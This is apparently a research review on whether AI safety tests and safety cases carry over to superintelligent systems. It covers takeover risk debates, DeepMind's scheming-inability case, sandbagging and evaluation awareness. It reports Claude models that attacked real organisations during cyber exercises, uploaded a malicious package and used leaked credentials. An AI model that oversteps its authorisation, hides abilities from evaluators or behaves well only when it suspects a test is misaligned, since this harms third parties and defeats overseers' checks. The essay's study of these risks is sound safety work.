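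Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a plan for superintelligences to police each other would itself have to work the first time. Yudkowsky adds that the AIs could negotiate a division of resources that left people with nothing. The reply is correct about the plan as a whole, but a plan with several AIs can succeed even if one of them is misaligned. If five AIs each have an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all five are misaligned is 1 in 100,000. If they share a training method that has a 5% chance of misaligning all of them, that chance is at least 5%. Reactor safety has the same common-cause problem, and AIs trained in similar ways on similar data are unlikely to fail independently.

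A different objection is that most misalignment would not be fatal. An AI that cheats to get a higher score is misaligned, but it may not try to seize power. Yudkowsky accepts that mild failures of superintelligence are conceivable, but replies that this does not help if a severe one is also possible. His reply preserves the claim that there is only one attempt, but the risk is still lower if the objection is right. If an AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and one misaligned AI in ten would seize power, the chance of a takeover is 5%. The dispute is then about how often a misaligned AI would seize power, which the before-and-after argument does not determine.

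### Why good behaviour in tests might not last

Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. He knows the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his restraint is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI in a laboratory likewise has no realistic chance of taking over. A misaligned AI that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, also has a reason to behave well.

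Kokotajlo imagines a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is always 1 during tests and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other calculations, and nobody can read the code to find out how. Realistic tests are much easier to build for rockets and cars than for AIs, because rockets and cars do not try to work out whether they are being tested. Even an AI that never decided to deceive anyone might change its mind after long discussions with thousands of copies of itself. It might also design successors that work differently inside from the AIs people had studied.

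Testers could try to convince a weaker AI that it has real power. *A Closer Look at Before and After* objects that an AI gullible enough to believe this is not the one that matters, and that being told about a weapon differs from having built one. Researchers could also examine an AI's internal workings, but they would need a theory of how AI minds work and change to predict what it would do with real power, and nobody could have checked that theory on an AI that had such power.

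Yudkowsky and Soares use Newtonian mechanics to illustrate the danger of relying on a theory outside the conditions where it was tested. The theory passed an enormous number of tests but fails near the speed of light. Newton's formula gives an object's kinetic energy as ½mv². At Mercury's orbital speed of about 47 kilometres per second, the formula is wrong by about two parts in 100 million. At 90% of the speed of light, the true energy is more than three times what the formula gives. Before Einstein, the warning signs were small anomalies, such as an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit.

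The example also suggests how researchers might avoid relying on a single attempt. Physicists can see Newton's formula fail by accelerating electrons close to the speed of light, without launching a spacecraft. If AI researchers could find a system that was as easy to test and showed the relevant failure, they would not have to discover it with a superintelligence.

### Gradual progress

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject the sharp line between before and after. They argue that most technologies improve in small steps and that AI will pass through a long middle range, in which it has some power to resist but not enough to win. They compare an AI in that range to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which could not conquer the world. They argue that people would be able to see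 and correct problems during this period, and add that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found problems and fixed them.

Yudkowsky replies that a gradual change helps only if people can respond faster than it happens. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built before the Second World War. In 1940 the German army went through a gap in the Ardennes forest. Its units crossed the border one after another, but France did not have time to rebuild its defences between the first and the last.

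Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on *Irretrievability*, mostly agrees with Yudkowsky but points out that Germany also had only one attempt, and won. He thinks the difficulty comes instead from the difference between safe tests and the real situation, and from how hard the task itself is. He compares gradual progress to testing the first atomic bomb in stages. Someone who fears that a bomb will ignite the atmosphere gains little from first exploding one with a tenth of the yield, then one with two-tenths, and so on.

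Small steps can still be very informative if they measure the right thing, as when physicists measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, or when EBR-II reactor staff used each mild test to check their model. A series of AI systems that merely behave well is more like the series of small bombs. It becomes more like the reactor tests if researchers predict how each new system will behave when it gains some real power, and then check their predictions.

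The middle range might also produce failed takeover attempts. Carlsmith mentions that people might catch AIs in the act and learn from it. Such attempts would be most likely if some AIs acted while their chances were poor, perhaps because they expected people to replace them. A patient AI would wait, so the absence of failed attempts would be only weak evidence of safety.

### What the two sides agree on

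Much of the argument since 2022 has been about whether having only one attempt means that nobody can learn anything beforehand. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, accused Yudkowsky of often conflating the two claims. Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but expected them to learn a lot from experiments and earlier failures. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, complained that Yudkowsky's framing downplayed trial and error. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in similar enough but less dangerous situations.

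Yudkowsky's 2026 post accepts that engineers learned from earlier space probes and would have done far worse with Mars Observer otherwise, but argues that they did not learn enough to save it. He denies ever having proposed to get everything right from theory alone. Even in *AGI Ruin*, the 2022 essay that provoked Christiano's reply, he did not claim that alignment would be impossible for human science with a century and unlimited retries.

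Some commenters thought Christiano and Marks had misrepresented Yudkowsky, while others found their summaries fair or only mildly exaggerated. The post makes this dispute less important because both sides now accept that some attempts will be critical and that experiments on weaker systems are useful. They disagree about how much of what people learn will carry over, as one commenter on *Irretrievability* noted, and the post does not give the details needed to settle this.

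A simple formula isolates this quantity. Suppose an AI is safe only if its safety method works in tests and then carries over:

P(safe) = P(works in tests) × P(carries over, given that it works in tests)

| Chance the method works in tests | Chance of safety if 10% of working methods carry over | Chance of safety if 90% carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 99% | 10% | 89% |

Better testing nearly doubles the chance of safety in both columns. Someone who expects 90% of working methods to carry over to superintelligence will think good test results solve most of the problem. Someone who expects 10% to carry over can value the same experiments and still expect disaster nine times in ten. The argument has gone on for so long because nobody has measured the true percentage.

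Experiments could also raise the second factor by showing why a method works. In his clarification on the same page, Marks says preparation would be more useful with more time with the weaker AIs, better use of that time, and a closer resemblance between the weaker and stronger systems. He expects such work could substantially change the chance of catastrophe. He also says Yudkowsky often explains how some preparation could fail but rarely engages with the most plausible reasons for expecting it to help.

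One of those reasons is that earlier AIs could do safety research. Researchers can study a kind of misalignment in weak systems if it appears early, and if it appears late, they can first get a great deal of research out of AIs that do not yet have it. But a fix for early misalignment might not work on later systems, and late misalignment might appear before the research is finished. Kokotajlo expects that the first AIs able to deceive their developers will find it much easier to make the next generation smarter than to make it reliably aligned.

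### Christiano's warning

Despite his confidence in experiments, Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AIs pursuing their own goals run the world and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an individual fighting the US military.

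Paul Christiano, interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), put the chance of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. The takeover estimate includes the possibility that they will slow down, so dividing it by the one-in-three figure would not give the risk from superintelligence. He thought the risk in the next year would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if they go as fast as they can.

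According to Patel, Christiano expects better grading of AI behaviour to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. In the meantime, he wants companies to stop work on better algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying they should do so "right now".

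Evan Hubinger of Anthropic holds a similar combination of views. Writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he said most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Other researchers disagree more sharply. When Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, in August 2026, he said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*. Someone can therefore believe that tests are very informative without thinking that the risk is either small or close to certain.

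### Parables and falsifiability

Barnett and colleagues think the book offers too little evidence for anyone to assess such a risk. In the chapter that explains why AIs would be misaligned, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between fictional aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and found effectively no empirical research. They accept that nobody can produce a dangerous superintelligence as evidence, but they say a theory about training methods should also make predictions about existing AIs, and that otherwise it is unfalsifiable.

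The supplement lists real cases of bad behaviour, such as models that cheated on programming tasks or blackmailed people in experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares see these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and blackmail are human behaviours, and that the bad cases are rare. They compare suspicion of a well-behaved AI to suspicion that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone, which is possible but not plausible without specific evidence.

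Barnett and colleagues also criticize the book's analogy between AI training and evolution. Evolution shapes a brain only through genes, which hold none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training adjusts the network's connections directly. They therefore expect a closer match between what developers train for and what they get.

One commenter on their essay replied that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so a logical argument can be valid before there are data. This is a fair defence of the claim that safety must transfer across an untested change, because that claim follows from the other premises. It is a weaker defence of the claim that AIs trained by present methods will almost certainly have goals that conflict with ours. That claim is about how training works, so current systems should provide at least some evidence for or against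 it.

The objection applies to the optimists too. Years of fixing chatbots show that developers can correct systems too weak to stop them, but extending this record to superintelligence also requires assuming that it transfers. The cookie comparison depends on long experience of how people behave when they have a real opportunity to poison their colleagues. Nobody has that kind of experience with AIs that have a real opportunity to take over.

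A year after the essay, Erdil debated Kokotajlo on the podcast that had interviewed Christiano. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a rapid burst of AI progress would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought society needed a plan either way. They disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and about how much one can infer about this from the generally pleasant behaviour of current AIs.

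### Safety measures that postpone failure

If small early failures teach people how to prevent large ones, preventing the small failures might do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne develop a stronger version of this worry in *AI Safety*. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to help her climb higher. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall from a greater height.

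The argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur, where "failure" means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle because the argument seems sound but its conclusion is very implausible, and they ask which premise to reject.

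An optimist can deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. They think the same obstacles apply to limiting the damage from a failure. They concede that some measures both prevent failure and limit its damage, just as handles on a cliff make climbing easier and give a falling climber something to grab.

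The argument is weakest where it treats the first failure as a guide to everything that follows. Suppose that, without a safety measure, an early failure kills 10,000 people. Let c be the chance that development then continues to a later failure that kills a billion. With the measure, there is no early failure, and the chance of the large one is f. The expected deaths are

without the measure: 10,000 + c × 1,000,000,000

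with the measure: f × 1,000,000,000

The measure saves lives in expectation if f is less than c + 0.00001. If c is 30% and f is 20%, it saves about 100 million lives. But c might be only 5% if the early failure would frighten people into stopping or teach them how to avoid the later one. With f still at 20%, the measure would then lead to about 150 million more deaths in expectation.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that people learn from failures. They answer, in their climbing analogy, that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb. This does not follow if an early fall changes how people climb afterwards. They also admit that the calculation becomes complicated when a catastrophe may be coming regardless of what happens first.

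Past accidents are a poor reason to rely on a low value of c, since earlier warnings about Chernobyl's type of reactor did not lead to the changes that would have prevented the disaster. AI companies might respond to an early failure by removing its visible signs without fixing the cause. Such a safety measure is the closest real equivalent to the climber's chalk, because it makes people willing to build a more powerful system without making that system safer. A measure that reveals why an AI misbehaves is different, because people can learn from it that they should stop building more powerful systems.

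## What current AI safety cases claim and how reviewers judged them

Some AI companies now write safety cases, which set out their reasons for judging a new model safe enough to use. Two papers brought the format into AI in 2024. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, noted that six British industries already used it, and sorted the arguments a developer might make. The simplest is an inability argument, that the AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe. For a stronger system, a developer would have to argue that safeguards would stop it from causing one, or that it would not do harm even though it could. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, supported using safety cases but acknowledged that it was still unclear what one would look like.

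The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made safety cases part of its research programme the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Engineers can call an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are only one step. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because their tests found nothing wrong with it. One published template used test results alone to support the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. It left out the argument linking the results to the claim, where a developer would have to state the transfer premise.

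Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put more of the blame on the technology in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Engineers usually write safety cases for machines that they designed to a specification and whose ways of failing they can list. AI developers, however, discover what a model can do only after training it. They often have no correct answer to compare its output with, so they argue that it does no worse than an existing system, which may never have been assessed for safety. A supplier may also change its model without notifying the companies that have built products on it.

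Both criticisms can be right, because a developer that cannot specify what a model will do can still keep a list of hazards and record why it chose one training method over another.

### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

In May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro when used inside the company. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers, some of them specialists in safety assurance, examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). They praised it for being unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, and this explicitness also made it easier to criticise.

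DeepMind's top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". A claim of this kind avoids the harder task of showing that the model is aligned. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of them.

Stealth here means the ability to act as covertly as the most skilled people can. Situational awareness means an AI system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and DeepMind thought a basic level would be enough for harm. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

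DeepMind based the first premise on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. For the second premise, the researchers ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the model did poorly on most of the important ones.

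Needing to show only one missing ability makes the case look strong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough awareness. If these are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If there is also a 5% chance that it has both abilities and hid them, the total is

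0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

and nearly all of that comes from the common cause. DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a possible flaw. Barrett and colleagues objected that the researchers neither ruled it out nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

### What the reviewers concluded

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.

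| Claim | Support for the claim about stealth | Support for the claim about situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The eleven awareness tests provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would. Nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Suppose a model without awareness is twice as likely to fail each distinct test as a model with it. Failing eleven independent tests would multiply the odds that the model lacks awareness by 2¹¹, or 2,048, while failing three would multiply them by 8. An observer who began at even odds would end up 99.95% sure after eleven failures and 89% sure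 after three. The reviewers published no such figures because they thought the inputs were too subjective.

Two of the five stealth tests gave real support to DeepMind's claim, and two counted weakly against it. In one of the tests that counted against it, current models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected, though this may show persuasiveness more than stealth.

Barrett and colleagues then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They did not try to show that the model would cause harm.

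The first counter-case is about relying on tests. A model may fail an awareness test because it lacks awareness, or because it has awareness and does not act on it. The tests also examined little more than the model. In use, a model works with stored memory, software tools, instructions and human reviewers, and the diagram of such a system by the safety case's reviewers had eleven components. The other components can make up for what the model lacks. For example, a model does not need to work out where it is running if its instructions already contain that information.

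In the second counter-case, the reviewers attack the comparison with employees by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. The losses from the CrowdStrike update were well above the threshold, and that case is enough to refute the general claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

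The third counter-case is that tests of a product are never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. Results for one version of a model may not apply to the next, and commercial pressure can weaken the oversight that the argument depends on.

The reviewers recommended that a developer state which decision the safety case supports, define the harm, describe the whole system and its users, list the hazards, and explain why any remaining doubts are acceptable. DeepMind, for example, did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Outside reviewers should analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis and, where possible, run the tests.

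These standards suit a decision to deploy a dangerous system, but the reviewers, who had little contact with DeepMind, could not tell whether it had used the case for such a decision or had written it as research. They described the gaps as typical of the field. DeepMind could easily fix some of them by defining severe harm in a sentence and by limiting the top claim to harm through scheming, as the text of its paper did. But nobody yet knows how to show that a model that fails these tests would also lack the tested abilities in real use.

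### Why inability arguments expire

An inability argument depends on the margin between what a model can do and what it would need to do to cause harm. Developers have a financial incentive to shrink that margin. Situational awareness, planning and an understanding of what others believe all make an AI agent more useful, and the last two also help it deceive.

Suppose the dangerous level of some ability is four times the level that testers measured, and the ability doubles every four months. The argument then holds for eight months, or for only four if progress becomes twice as fast. A developer can't do this calculation with real numbers, because nobody has established what the dangerous level is.

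The tests also lose their value as models improve. A sufficiently stealthy model would by definition defeat a test of stealth, so the result might look reassuring just after the claim had become false. Other tests stop working because models score too high on them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research had reached their ceiling by August 2026, so they can no longer show that a model lacks that ability.

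DeepMind expected its argument to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The outside review took six people three months of part-time work and was published almost a year after the safety case. The reviewers wanted developers to state in advance which changes would invalidate the argument, such as an update to the model, access to new tools or a jump in test scores. An expiry date alone is a poor substitute for naming these changes, since a model can gain access to new tools in an afternoon.

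### Models that suspect a test

A safety case has to use a model's behavior in tests to support claims about its behavior elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that inference. It reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it was being tested. The figures come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend.

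Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is 0.3% in conditions like those of the test. If its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the bound for those conditions is 3/40, or 7.5%. Even 7.5% may be too optimistic, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

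A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would have otherwise. The transfer premise depends on how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and developers have reported little about this. Anthropic found signs inside Mythos 5.2 connecting awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

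AISI has at least tried to make the settings more relevant. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could tell such a scenario from real deployment.

### Models that treated real systems as a test

Other models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for simulated ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen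 systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first said in July that the models had attacked real targets because they took them for part of the simulation. It later withdrew this explanation because what the models had written did not support so strong a conclusion. Researchers edited what Mythos 5 could see and reran the exercise from various points. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue its task.

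Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated the exercise as permission to attack it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

These incidents undermine the assumption that good test results hold outside the tests. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had combined conflicting evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When researchers later built a test that did, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. More runs of the old tests would probably not have revealed the problem.

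The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30% of runs. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was training or awareness of being tested. Anthropic was cautious because the reconstruction was a simulation, and the newer models did harm only after stating this.

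AISI had its own incident, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was then its normal practice, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

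The AISI team advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a misaligned model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, so suspicion weakens a good result much more than a bad one. A bad result in an obviously artificial test could still exaggerate the danger, but after these incidents a developer can't simply dismiss it as play-acting.

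The incidents were also rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case as severe. Each model involved worked alone on its assigned task and did not try to hide its actions. These findings are reassuring about the conditions the transcripts cover, but few of the transcripts involve situations like the one that went wrong.

### Anthropic's risk reports

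Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve much the same purpose as safety cases, and the nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed several of them. As its models have improved, Anthropic has changed its argument. In its report on Mythos Preview, it no longer argued mainly that the model could not do harm, and relied more on how the model tended to behave and on the safeguards around it. It described the model as its best-aligned so far and much more capable than its predecessors, and judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

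| Anthropic's report | Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Sabotage by AI | Very low but not negligible risk | Agreed |
| February 2026 | AI automating research | Very low risk | The report did not adequately support this |
| August 2026 | AI automating research | Low risk | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

The first row comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and the second from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The August report also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

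The warning threshold concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

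The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

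A difference of 0.03 is far too small to measure reliably here. The public wording was close to Anthropic's best estimate but omitted the substantial chance that it had already passed the threshold. METR's *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. The understatement still matters because inability arguments, which rest on a model being too weak to cause a catastrophe, stop being valid sooner when progress is faster.

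On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Readers cannot fully check METR's work either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, but the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR had less access for an earlier review, *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review but did not, and it removed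 nothing.

### Whether imperfect cases are worth writing

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, meaning thorough arguments that the risk of catastrophe is very low, if powerful AI arrives soon. Gathering enough evidence would probably require a company to accept a long delay while its competitors went ahead. According to Feakins and colleagues, he also worries that writing such a case harms people's thinking, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons it might not be.

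The record so far supports his prediction. Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think these errors were dangerous for that model, but admitted that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Barrett and colleagues add that testing behaviour cannot establish the very low failure rates a high-assurance case needs, just as it could not for aircraft software.

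Feakins and colleagues reply that his objection applies to safety cases written at the end of development. In older industries, engineers collect evidence about hazards by preparing the case.

A safety case that falls short can still expose the assumptions behind a decision. Reviewers could use the CrowdStrike failure against DeepMind only because DeepMind had written down its premise about people under ordinary oversight. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but now thinks they reveal a lot that the company did not have to disclose. He also complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic sometimes concedes an objection without changing its conclusion.

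His complaint suggests a practical test for an imperfect case, whether the developer has said what result would change its decision. Anthropic's threshold of two partly passes because METR could compare it with data and dispute the public wording. DeepMind's claim about severe harm fails because, without a definition, no incident could clearly contradict it.

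## Which kinds of evidence carry over to superintelligent systems

A safety case for a superintelligence would have to use the same kinds of evidence that people used for reactors, weapons, spacecraft, asteroids, colliders, Mars samples and viruses. Each kind supports a claim about an untested regime only if a particular condition holds. People can often check that condition in advance, even when they can't check the claim.

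Comparisons with older technologies can help even where AI differs from them, although some writers think the differences are too great. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons do not require a close similarity. Learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful, for example. Similarly, engineers cannot infer an AI's failure rate from a reactor's, but they can use evidence from reactors to ask whether one event might disable several of an AI's safeguards at once.

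| Kind of evidence | Condition it needs | A case that met it | A case that did not | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free operation | Enough trials in the conditions of use | Airliners after decades of service | Claims that a reactor melts less than once in a million years | Met for everyday use, but not for AIs able to take over |
| Partial tests | A good reason to think the result carries over | The stepwise tests of the EBR-II reactor | Slow parachute tests for a supersonic landing | Partly met between one model and the next |
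| Theory | Laws checked independently, and no important process left out | Ignition of the atmosphere | The yield of Castle Bravo | Not met |
| Natural analogues | Nature has run the same process at least as severely | Cosmic rays striking dense stars | Martian meteorites | Not met |
| Margins | A measured distance to a known point of failure | Fuel temperatures in the LOFT reactor | Schiaparelli's rotation sensor | Not met |
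| Containment | A barrier that holds whatever is inside | The containment building at Three Mile Island | The Apollo quarantine | Not reliably met, even for current models |
| Track record | Earlier products that resemble the new one | The second sky crane landing | Mars Observer's parts from Earth satellites | Weakly met, because each generation differs |
| Expert estimates | Feedback on earlier estimates | Weapons designers before 1992 | The 1957 poll on reactor accidents | Not met for loss of control |

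### Failure-free operation

Chatbots answer billions of queries a day. By the rule of three, a billion queries without a particular failure would put the rate of that failure on similar queries below three in a billion, with 95% confidence. But no AI has yet had a realistic chance of taking over, so there have been no trials of how one would behave in that situation.

Developers also have to decide on a release before the large record exists, usually after a few hundred or a few thousand test queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from the small test to the large deployment. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that looks harmless may still produce dangerous instructions once in a million answers. The paper estimates this probability, p, for each test query and studies the ten highest values. As the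 number of queries n grows, the highest p grows and ln(1/p) falls roughly as a power of n, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies ln(1/p) by about the same factor.

Suppose the highest p is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Then ln(1/p) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecast is

10,000 queries: ln(1/p) ≈ 6.1, so p ≈ 1 in 460

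100,000 queries: ln(1/p) ≈ 4.1, so p ≈ 1 in 60

A developer who had seen no failures in the test would have reason to expect some after release.

The team tested this on Claude models with queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a smaller trial that counted any useful instructions as a success, they correctly predicted three times in four whether some query would succeed on more than half of attempts. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or shutdown-avoiding answers to multiple-choice questions.

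Jones and colleagues checked deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. The model and the source of the queries were the same in the test and the deployment, and they did not study what happens when the kind of query changes. Their method therefore extrapolates from test results to a larger number of trials in the same regime, but does not forecast how a different model with new opportunities would behave.

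### Partial tests from one model to the next

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes forecasts that carry over from one model to another. The forecasters ran a new model on a sample of real traffic from before its release and measured how often it misbehaved. They tested the method on past data for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour without knowing the outcome. In 84% of cases across all the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, they correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall.

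The method did best when behaviour changed a lot. In 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the assumption that the old rate would continue. For smaller changes, it did so in only 3 of 9. This pattern is useful because developers most need to know about large changes. The forecasters can also compare each prediction with what users experience and correct their method before the next release, much as the EBR-II staff did between tests. This works as long as each release leaves people able to make another.

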